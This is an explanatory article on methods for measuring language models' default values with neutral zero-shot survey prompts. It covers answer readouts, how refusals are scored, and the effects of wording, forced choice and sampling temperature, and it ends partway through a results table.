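# Measuring a language model's default values with neutral zero-shot prompts: the effects of wording, temperature and missing examples

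## What are default values, and what is a zero-shot carrier prompt?

People often ask large language models for text that involves value judgements, such as career advice or a summary of a debate about immigration. Researchers in computer science and the social sciences therefore try to measure which values a model expresses when nobody has asked it to take a particular side. They usually use a method from opinion research: they put a survey question or moral dilemma inside a short neutral instruction, send it to the model and record the answer. The answers to a few dozen or a few hundred such questions form a profile, which researchers can compare with those of other models or human populations.

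A model's default values are the value-laden answers it gives when the prompt requests no persona, role or value. This definition leaves open whether anything lasting in the model produces those answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which helped make the method popular, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used "LM opinions" as shorthand and held that models have no opinions of their own and only reflect those of the people who shaped them.

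### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

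The token is commonly selected either by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model is given a question with four numbered answers and assigns the token "2" a probability of 0.70 and the token "1" a probability of 0.25. Greedy decoding returns "2" every time, while a hundred random draws return "2" about seventy times and "1" about twenty-five times. A setting called temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. "The model's answer" may therefore mean the most probable option, one random draw, or the whole spread of probabilities. Researchers have to choose a readout, the method for obtaining a score from the model.

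Default values also depend on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it from the internet, and may well follow a survey question with another survey question. An instruction-tuned model has had further training, typically on sample dialogues and people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers the question. This training can also change the values the model expresses. When Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models of both kinds, the answers of those tuned on human feedback had moved towards the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, gave President Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A default value is therefore a property of one trained version of a model and may not survive the next update.

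### The parts of the prompt

The carrier prompt is the fixed, neutral wording that surrounds every test item. It is zero-shot if it contains no examples to guide the model's answer, as *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2024) defines the term.

"Carrier prompt" is a descriptive label, not an established term. It resembles the carrier phrase of speech research, a fixed sentence into which the experimenter inserts each test word in turn. Papers more often use the terms "prompt template" or "base instruction", and a literature search will need several others. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, call the method "default prompting". Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey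 Respondents*, call it "vanilla", and *Do LLMs have consistent values?* uses "standard prompting".

A question about leisure shows the parts of such a prompt. It comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of what people believe and care about. The example wording below is typical of these prompts.

| Part | Example wording | Same for every item? |
|---|---|---|
| System message | You answer survey questions. | Yes |
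| Instruction | Read the question and choose one of the options. | Yes |
| Item | How important is leisure time in life? | No |
| Options | 1 Very important; 2 Rather important; 3 Not very important; 4 Not at all important | Only where the scale is the same |
| Answer format | Reply with the number only. | Yes |

The system message is text that whoever runs the model places before the user's words. It usually sets out a general role or rules, though some studies leave it empty. The instruction turns the item into a task. The answer format is there mostly to help software read thousands of replies, but it also keeps the model from qualifying its answer or objecting to the question. A prompt that requires one of the listed options is called a forced choice.

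Published carrier prompts fill these slots differently. Durmus and colleagues gave almost no instruction. They supplied the question, the options and the opening words of the model's reply, ending with a bracket that the model had to follow with a letter. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) say that the most common practice is a prompt with only a general instruction, the question and the options. In their version, they ask for the option that "best matches your beliefs". Taday Morocho and colleagues don't mention beliefs in their vanilla prompt, which instructs the model to answer a World Values Survey question with a number, without words or punctuation.

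Researchers must also choose how to word the item. The original question, as Our World in Data's *Rather important in life* (2025) reproduces it, is about the importance of leisure time "in your life", but a model has no leisure time. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often, which turns a report about oneself into a judgement about people in general. Taday Morocho and colleagues use "in life" in an item about friends, which doesn't specify whose life is meant. These are slightly different questions, though none is wrong, and the difference can matter when comparing a model's answers with those of human respondents.

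On the leisure item, the American data of the World Values Survey (2024), collected in 2017 from 2,596 people, show that 38.8% chose "very important" (coded 1), 49.5% "rather important" (2), 10.3% "not very important" (3) and 0.8% "not at all important" (4). A model that always answers "2" matches the most common American answer but does not reproduce the variation in Americans' answers.

### What the restrictions are for

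The neutral zero-shot set-up consists largely of things left out, and each omission removes a rival explanation of the answer.

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular sort of person, and it can greatly change the result. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% when asked the plain question and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would answer. Only about 31% of actual Russian respondents chose that option, so the second figure reflects the model's inaccurate picture of Russians. Researchers who want the model's own default therefore leave the persona out, but this does not make the answers culturally neutral. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the persona-free answers of a system called JEV on a scale from its American personas (0) to its Saudi personas (1).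 The default was near the American end, at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

Examples in a prompt can also bias the answers, though less obviously. The university teaching slides *How to Querry LLMs* (Wang and Mondorf, 2024) explain few-shot prompting as a demonstration of the desired behaviour. The prompt shows several customer comments labelled "positive" or "negative", then an unlabelled one, and the model continues the pattern. In a study of values, an example that rates work "1" would show the model an opinion as well as the answer format. When Shen and colleagues wanted one example to show the format, they asked which animal lives in the water, because the answer has nothing to do with values.

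Researchers fix the temperature so that differences between answers cannot come from different settings, but they disagree about which setting to use. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) uses T = 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, partly because higher settings sometimes produced replies that its software could not sort into values. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), a study of how models play simple games, argues for looking only at the most probable token because the aim is to study the model's underlying behaviour, independent of the randomness of sampling. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) instead allows some randomness, because at T = 0 a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt each time, so repeating the prompt would not show how stable the answer is. T = 0 does not guarantee reproducible output, however, according to *Evaluating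 the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*.

Finally, each item goes into a fresh conversation. The model computes its next probabilities from everything earlier in the conversation, so a model that has just rated work "very important" may rate leisure differently than it would have otherwise. There are good reasons to break this rule when studying how answers relate to each other. Libovický put 143 questions to each model in a single conversation to find out whether its answers to different questions were coherent in the way a person's are, and *Do LLMs have consistent values?* also examines the correlations between answers from the same session.

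Suppose a researcher observes that a model, on a certain day and at a certain temperature, answered "2" to a certain string of text. To infer that the model tends to treat leisure as rather important, the researcher has to assume that the model would give the same answer if asked again, that it would still do so if the prompt were reworded without changing its meaning, and that the answer has some bearing on what the model writes when leisure comes up in an ordinary task.

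The restrictions support this inference only in part. They rule out a persona, an example or an earlier answer as the cause of the "2", and a constant carrier prompt makes the answers to different items easier to compare. But a study that uses only one wording cannot show how the answers would change with another, and even a bare question may act as a context. Taday Morocho and colleagues drew one answer per item at T = 0.3, did not vary the seed or the phrasing, and present their results as estimates for that set-up alone. Inferring a model's behaviour from its answers is even harder. Libovický points out that surveys of people assume some link between what respondents say and how they behave, and that nothing guarantees such a link in a language model.

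### The instruments and the early studies

Studies in this field often use five kinds of test. The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, asks national samples of at least 1,200 adults several hundred questions on topics such as family, religion and politics. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, respondents read a one-sentence description of a person and rate how similar they are to that person. *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models* (Hyland, Newsham and Prince, 2026) used the revised version. The Political Compass Test uses respondents' agreement or disagreement with political propositions to place them on an economic and a social axis. Moral dilemmas describe a situation in which values conflict, and the model says what to do or how far it agrees with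 a proposed judgement. In pairwise choices, the model repeatedly picks one of two countries, outcomes or actions, and the researcher builds a ranking from the results.

Two datasets from 2023 shaped much of the field as it is now. For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the American pollster Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, then compared the resulting distribution with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it. On most topics, a model's default opinions differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' opinions differ from Republicans' on climate change.

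GlobalOpinionQA extended the idea beyond the United States. Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic assembled 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and used them to test one of the company's models. The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also far more lopsided than human opinion. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues warn that these surveys were not designed for language models, which limits their validity as measures of a model. Later users of the dataset have not always repeated this warning.

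According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the results of such questionnaires shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer options. Researchers turned to pairwise choices partly for this reason, since these need no rating scale and can be presented in both orders. Questionnaires are still in use, however. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) instead uses the survey as a human baseline for the advice that three models gave, at T = 0, to people who described a problem and asked what they should do.

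These studies have a similar purpose, but their procedures vary. Libovický tabulated 25 earlier publications that used standardised surveys to evaluate the values of language models. Five used the model's token scores, three used greedy decoding, one looked at the ten most probable tokens, and one did not specify its method. The other fifteen sampled answers or appear to have done so; the table has a question mark beside seven of them. Of the fifteen, seven drew a single answer per question and four drew a hundred. Nine of the 25 publications used personas, and 22 asked for a categorical answer such as a number or a letter.

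Methods vary even among the nine publications that used the World Values Survey, alone or with another instrument. They include token scores, greedy decoding, single samples, six samples, a hundred samples and the unspecified method. If two of these publications report different values for a model, the difference may come from the model version, the prompt or the way answers were converted to numbers, and it is often impossible to tell which from the published results alone. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* and also found it unclear how the studies relate to one another.

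## How is a model's reply turned into a value score?

Researchers commonly score a model's answer to the leisure question in one of four ways. They can look up the probability of the answer's first token or of the whole option text, search the model's written reply for one of the options, or let the model write freely and have a judge decide which position the reply takes. The same model can get a different score from each method.

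### Reading the probabilities

For the first-token readout, the software sends the prompt and looks at the scores for the next token before the model writes anything. It keeps only the scores of the valid answers, here "1" to "4", and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the raw score of option i, and the sum runs over the four options. In the earlier example, the model gives "2" a probability of 0.70 and "1" a probability of 0.25. If "3" and "4" get 0.01 each and the remaining 0.03 goes to openings such as "As" or "I", rescaling raises "2" to 0.72 and "1" to 0.26. The result would be the same if the four digits had shared only 3% of the probability in these proportions and the other 97% had gone to the opening words of a refusal.

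This readout takes little compute, because one pass through the model yields the whole distribution, but it needs access to token probabilities. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that some companies don't provide them and that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens. It's also easy to look up the wrong token. Models often treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one, and Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

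A bigger problem is that an instruction-tuned model may start its reply with "Sure", or with an explanation of why it has no opinions, instead of the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, took 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA and compared the most probable option letter with the answer that each of six models went on to write. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained part of the gap, but a considerable share had other causes.

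The second readout scores the full text of each option, such as "2 Rather important". The software places each option after the prompt in turn and records the probability of every token in it. Simply multiplying these probabilities would penalise long options, so researchers use perplexity, which averages over the n tokens:

PPL = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

A low perplexity means that the model assigns the text a high probability. Shen and colleagues divide each option's inverse perplexity by the sum of the inverse perplexities for all options. For example, if one option has two tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, its inverse perplexity is 0.6. If the only other option has two tokens at 0.3 each, its inverse perplexity is 0.3, and the two options score 0.67 and 0.33. The method suits base models, which may not follow instructions, but it rarely works with commercial models because it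 needs the probability of text that the model did not generate.

### Reading the text

A researcher who has only a chat window can ask the question N times and estimate an option's probability as the number of times it appears divided by N. This estimate is rough when N is small. Shen and colleagues note that with five samples at T = 0.7, an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing.

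Software then has to find the answer in each reply. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, looked for an exact match with one of the options, then for common variants, then for matching word stems. Such rules work well on short replies and poorly on conversational ones. Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching agreed with human labels 55% of the time, while a small language model they had trained on about 1,000 labelled replies agreed 99% of the time.

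Models that reason at length before answering need a different rule. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of models' preferences, lets the model reason, asks it to finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", and uses only the letter after that marker. Another solution is restricted generation, in which the software blocks every token that does not belong to a valid answer. This guarantees a usable reply, even from a model that would otherwise decline to answer.

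With the fourth readout the model answers in its own words, and a person, a trained classifier or another language model labels the reply. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 replies to political statements from 11 models, most of them in free text, and trained a classifier to label each as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement. Their final score is half the difference between the two results:

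bias = (bias towards right-wing statements − bias towards left-wing statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% scores 0.5 on those. If it agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, it scores −0.2 on those. Its overall score is the right-wing score minus the left-wing score, divided by two, which gives −0.35. Neutral replies count in the totals, which pulls the score towards zero.

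The weak point is the judge that labels the replies. Faulborn and colleagues kept only the labels their classifier assigned with a confidence of at least 0.9, which discarded about a third of the data. Hedged replies are probably harder to classify than blunt ones, so a filter like this may make models look more opinionated than they are.

### What happens to refusals

Suppose a researcher draws ten replies to the leisure question and gets "1" four times, "2" once and five refusals. There is no agreed way to score this. Scherrer and colleagues leave invalid answers out. Shen and colleagues divide each one equally among the options, on the grounds that it carries no information. In a study of Swiss politics, Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gives missing questionnaire answers the midpoint of the scale. The treatments lead to different scores:

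| Treatment of the five refusals | Share of "1" | Share of "2" | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| Divide them among the four options | 52.5% | 22.5% | 1.85 |
| Replace them with the midpoint, 2.5 | 40% | 10% | 1.85 |
| Report them as a separate category | 40% | 10% | None |

Leaving refusals out can make answers from only half the sample look like a firm opinion, while replacing them with a middle value makes the model look moderate. Scherrer and colleagues also use a middle value when a model gives no valid answer to a version of a dilemma. They set the probability of each action to 0.5, which is also what an evenly divided model would get.

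This matters because refusals can be common and non-random. Barmettler asked models to vote on Swiss referendums, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given a brief German summary but 13% of the time when given the full official text. Grok 4.20 refused more often with longer texts. Mistral Large refused 42% of the Romansh-language votes and voted yes in 82% of the rest. Counting its refusals as no would lower the yes share to about 48%.

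Dropping the difficult questions can narrow the range of topics that the score covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared models with European survey respondents, kept only the questions that every model had answered. This removed eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions.

### How the readouts compare

Shen and colleagues tested both probability readouts and sampled text on 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They used open models of various sizes, three prompt styles and several arrangements of the answer options. For the sampled text, they drew ten replies per question at T = 1. They measured how often the top answer changed between versions and how much the whole distribution shifted.

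The perplexity of the whole option was the most robust readout on average. Sampled text was not consistently more robust than the first token to changes in prompt style, although in the Llama and Qwen models it was less sensitive to the order and labels of the options. This partly contradicts *Look at the Text* (2024), which found written answers more robust in instruction-tuned models. Larger models were more consistent with every readout, but mid-sized ones changed their top answer often enough that the researchers advise caution even when a study averages over several prompts.

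A readout that gave every option the same probability, whatever the question, would be perfectly robust but useless, so Shen and colleagues also tested whether the scores were related to how models judge actions. For a survey question about the importance of family, one scenario has a spouse suggesting that elderly parents move in. The model separately rated two responses, preparing a room and looking for an assisted living facility nearby. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the probability that the model had given to the matching survey answers.

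In most cases the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sampled text did best for two of the Qwen models, at around 0.4, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios and nobody checked all of them by hand, so poor scenarios may partly explain the weak correlations. Still, the most robust readout was not a good guide to what models favour in concrete situations.

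Ahnert and colleagues ran a larger comparison, generating 32 million answers with eight methods, ten open models and four political surveys from the United States and Germany. Restricted generation performed best overall, and first-token probabilities did poorly. The researchers also reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, and measured agreement among the largest models' answers with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Kappa was 0.74 with restricted choice, 0.76 when the models answered freely and then classified their own replies, and 0.27 with first-token probabilities. Letting models reason first did not consistently help.

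These results may not carry over to default values. Ahnert and colleagues gave the models personas and asked them to predict how particular people had answered, so "best" means closest to the human answers. A model's own default values have no correct answers to compare them with. The agreement scores are more relevant, since any measurement should stay much the same when the labels change, but they also come from prompts with personas.

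### MoralChoice: averaging over forms of a question

If the wording affects the answer, a researcher can ask the same question in several ways and average the answers. Scherrer and colleagues did this in 2023 with MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short dilemmas with two actions each. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to die.

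The researchers wrote three templates, which ask the model to answer A or B, to repeat the action it would take, or to say yes or no to whether it prefers the first action to the second. Each template was used with the actions in both orders, giving six forms of each dilemma. The researchers gave these to 28 models at a temperature of 1 and sampled ten replies per form for the ambiguous dilemmas and five for the clear ones.

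The basic quantity is the action likelihood, the total probability of all replies s that express a choice of action a in dilemma x:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every s that means a

Nobody can list every possible reply, so in practice this is the share of sampled replies that choose a. The marginal action likelihood averages it over the forms z, of which there are |Z| = 6:

p(a | Z(x)) = (1/|Z|) Σ p(a | z(x)), summed over the forms z

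To measure uncertainty they use entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the actions

With two actions, entropy is 0 when the model always picks the same one, about 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 1 for an even split.

Two models can have the same averages but behave very differently. Suppose one model chooses at random in all six forms, while another always picks the first action in three forms and the second action in the other three. Both have a marginal likelihood of 0.5 and a marginal entropy of 1. Scherrer and colleagues distinguish them by also computing the entropy within each form and averaging it across forms. This average is 1 for the random model and 0 for the other, which is certain of its choice in each form but changes it with the wording. When the forms are weighted equally, the marginal entropy is the sum of this average and a term that measures disagreement between forms.

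Most models chose the common-sense action in the clear dilemmas and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. A few, including GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, had clear preferences even in the ambiguous dilemmas, and these three largely agreed with each other. Some of the smallest models looked uncertain in the clear dilemmas because they answered each form of the question confidently but their answers changed between forms.

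Researchers still have to use their judgement to choose the question forms. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six equally because nobody knows how often real users would phrase a dilemma in each way, and they say other weights could lead to different conclusions.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, apply similar reasoning to the Political Compass Test with 300 prompt configurations. They weight each option's score by that option's probability instead of recording one answer per proposition. They then separate variation within a prompt from variation between prompts.

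### Scores from pairwise choices

Pairwise choices need another step, because choosing A over B doesn't give either option a score. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of the world, asked which they would prefer and told them to respond only with "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped and pooled the answers, which gives the proportion of times the model chose one outcome over the other.

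They turned these proportions into scores with a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value of an outcome, its utility, varies a little from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. If the two utilities are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². The probability that A wins is the probability that this difference is above zero:

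P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If μA = 1, μB = 0 and both σ are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose A about 76% of the time. If both σ were 2 and the means stayed the same, that share would fall to about 64%.

The researcher adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted proportions match the observed ones as closely as possible. The fit can fail because the comparisons constrain each other. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, with every σ equal to 1, then A's μ must be two units above C's, and A should beat C about 92% of the time. If A wins only 60% of those comparisons, these values cannot be right. Mazeika and colleagues take a good overall fit as evidence that a model's preferences are coherent.

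The method requires a lot of queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared all 10,296 possible pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which would make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones.

Only differences between utilities matter, because adding 10 to every μ would leave all the predictions unchanged. A negative utility therefore doesn't show that a model considers an outcome bad. Since the prompt allows only two replies, indifference appears as a proportion near 50%. Always answering "A" gives the same result once the researcher pools the replies from both orders of the options.

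### Forced choice and free answers

The Political Compass Test also has no neutral answer. Each of its 62 propositions has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

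Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the propositions and the answer options at T = 0, without an instruction to choose. Four models, three of them versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave one only 75.8% of the time. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it presented arguments for both sides, and in only six it refused outright.

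They then added four increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. With these, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, and one Mistral model always did. The GPT-4 models still almost never chose an answer. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences.

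In a final experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B had to give an opinion on each proposition by writing a blog post or similar text. GPT-4 labelled these texts and matched human labels in at least 99% of the cases checked. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

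That one-sidedness suggests that the format encouraged agreement or disagreement, whatever the topic. Most of the changes also moved the models to the right on economic questions and in a libertarian direction on social ones. The free-text prompt still told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment shows the effect of writing an argument instead of picking a label. It provides little evidence of what the models would write if they could remain neutral.

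Later studies disagree about how much of the measured political lean comes from the format. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave an instruction-tuned model 84 open-ended political prompts and got balanced text every time, and suggests that the left-wing lean in earlier work may be an artefact of forcing models to choose an answer. That seems too strong as a general explanation, because Faulborn and colleagues mostly used free answers and still found that instruction-tuned models leaned left, although the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some, such as GPT-3.5.

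Newer models also differ from each other when they write freely. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, and Claude's on 31. Claude's texts consistently supported the proposition on another 21.

The effect of adding a neutral option varies between studies. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that it rarely shifted models' preferences by more than five percentage points. The effect was far larger in *Mind the Gap*, in which Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models chose "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in between 48.2% and 100% of their answers.

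The two findings are compatible because the first study looked at the direction of the remaining answers, while the second counted how many disappeared. But removing neutral answers can change a study's conclusions. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values twice, by its abstract answers and by its choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers let the model be neutral about the abstract values and excluded those answers. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

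*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as a consistent and practical basis for comparing many models, as long as the result isn't mistaken for unconstrained political reasoning. However, forced choice can make a moderate position hard to recognise. Debevc and colleagues average over different orders and labels of the options, so a model that answers at random or always picks the first option lands at the centre of the compass, as a true centrist might. They also found that scores changed when a model had to explain itself in free text before choosing.

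## What does sampling temperature do to the answers?

Sampling temperature can change the score, and averaging over more replies doesn't remove the effect. Researchers often mention the temperature only as a technical detail.

### The formula and a worked example

Temperature is a divisor in the softmax function. The software divides each raw score by T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

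p_T(i) = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower T widens the gaps between the scores, which favours the most likely options, and a higher T narrows them. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling them all to add up to one gives the same result as dividing the scores by T.

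Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 to the four answers to the leisure question, which range from "very important" (1) to "not at all important" (4). At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.2025, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.325, gives about 0.62, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.03. At T = 2, the rule takes square roots.

| T | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | Mean score | Standard deviation |
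|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 28% | 7% | 3% | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 53% | 30% | 11% | 6% | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 1.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 35% | 28% | 20% | 16% | 2.18 | 1.08 |

The answers spread out as the temperature rises. Their mean also moves by more than a whole point on a four-point scale, although the model and the question stay the same. The distribution is lopsided, so flattening it shifts probability from "1" towards the other end of the scale, and at very high temperatures the mean approaches the midpoint, 2.5. If the probabilities were symmetrical around the midpoint, the mean would be 2.5 at every temperature above 0.

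Changing the temperature can reverse a comparison between two models. A second model might give the same four answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.75, 0.04 and 0.01. At T = 1 its mean is 1.86 and the first model's is 1.90, so the second appears to value leisure slightly more. At T = 0 the second model scores 2 and the first scores 1, so the first appears to value leisure more.

Within a single question, temperature never changes which option is most likely. A study at T = 0 records that option but not how likely it was, so a model that would choose "1" 45% of the time gets the same score as one that would choose it 99% of the time.

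Temperature applies to every token in the vocabulary, so it also affects how often the model refuses. Suppose the model begins a refusal with probability 0.40 and divides the remaining 0.60 among the four answers in the same proportions as before, so that the answer "1" has a probability of 0.27. At T = 1 the model answers 60% of the time, but at T = 0 it always refuses, because a refusal is more likely than any single answer.

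Many studies combine temperature with nucleus sampling (top-p), which adds tokens in order from the most likely until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and excludes the rest. With T = 0.7 and a total of 0.9, the example model would never answer "4", because the first three options account for 94%. Its mean would fall from 1.70 to 1.55. Reporting the temperature without top-p therefore doesn't fully describe how the answers were drawn.

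### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Some researchers lower the temperature to get results that vary less between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper on the statistics of language model tests, advises against this. A test score varies by chance because the test could have included different questions and the model could have given different answers. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation in answers, but it also changes the quantity the researcher wants to estimate and can increase the variation in scores between questions.

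Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large pool of questions, and a researcher tests 100 of them to estimate the overall share of "yes" answers. At T = 1, with one answer per question, the variance of an answer is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from the random draw of each answer. At T = 0, the draw adds no variance, but probabilities above 0.5 become 1 and those below 0.5 become 0. The variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.05 at both temperatures.

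At T = 1, a researcher can improve the estimate by drawing many answers per question and averaging them. This removes most of the variance from sampling the answers and lowers the standard error to about 0.03. Repeating the questions at T = 0 barely improves the estimate. A temperature of 0 can also make the estimate wrong. If the probability of "yes" were 0.6 for every question, about 60% of the answers would be "yes" at T = 1, but 100% would be "yes" at T = 0.

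Miller recommends drawing several answers per question or using the token probabilities directly, since both reduce noise without changing what the test measures. His paper is mainly about tests of ability, but the argument also applies to tests of values. However, the variation between questions matters only if the questions represent a larger set, such as all political issues. A researcher interested only in the propositions of the Political Compass Test can ignore this variation, but T = 0 would still distort the average. T = 0 remains a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know the model's most likely answer and describes the result that way.

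### Why T = 0 is still not fully repeatable

At T = 0 there is no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 distinct replies. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

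The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ typically gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and it may order its additions differently for large and small batches. The token scores for one user's prompt can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

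Batch-invariant computation solves this by keeping the order of operations the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 replies were identical, although the model ran more slowly. The method makes a run repeatable as long as the model, hardware and software stay the same. It doesn't make the answers less sensitive to wording, and it can't reproduce an old result after a company updates its model.

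In a value survey, longer replies are more likely to differ between runs. The 1,000 replies about Feynman all began with the same 102 tokens, so a one-token answer to a survey question would probably change only if its top two options were nearly tied. If a model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, its replies have many more chances to diverge.

### Evidence that temperature changes the results

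Libovický compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, using four small open models and questions from the World Values Survey. The models either gave a number directly or explained their reasoning first. Libovický rescaled the answers to 0–1 and measured each model's distance from human respondents as the mean squared difference between its scores and the human average over all questions. The table shows the distances to American respondents.

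| Model | Direct answer, greedy | Direct answer, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
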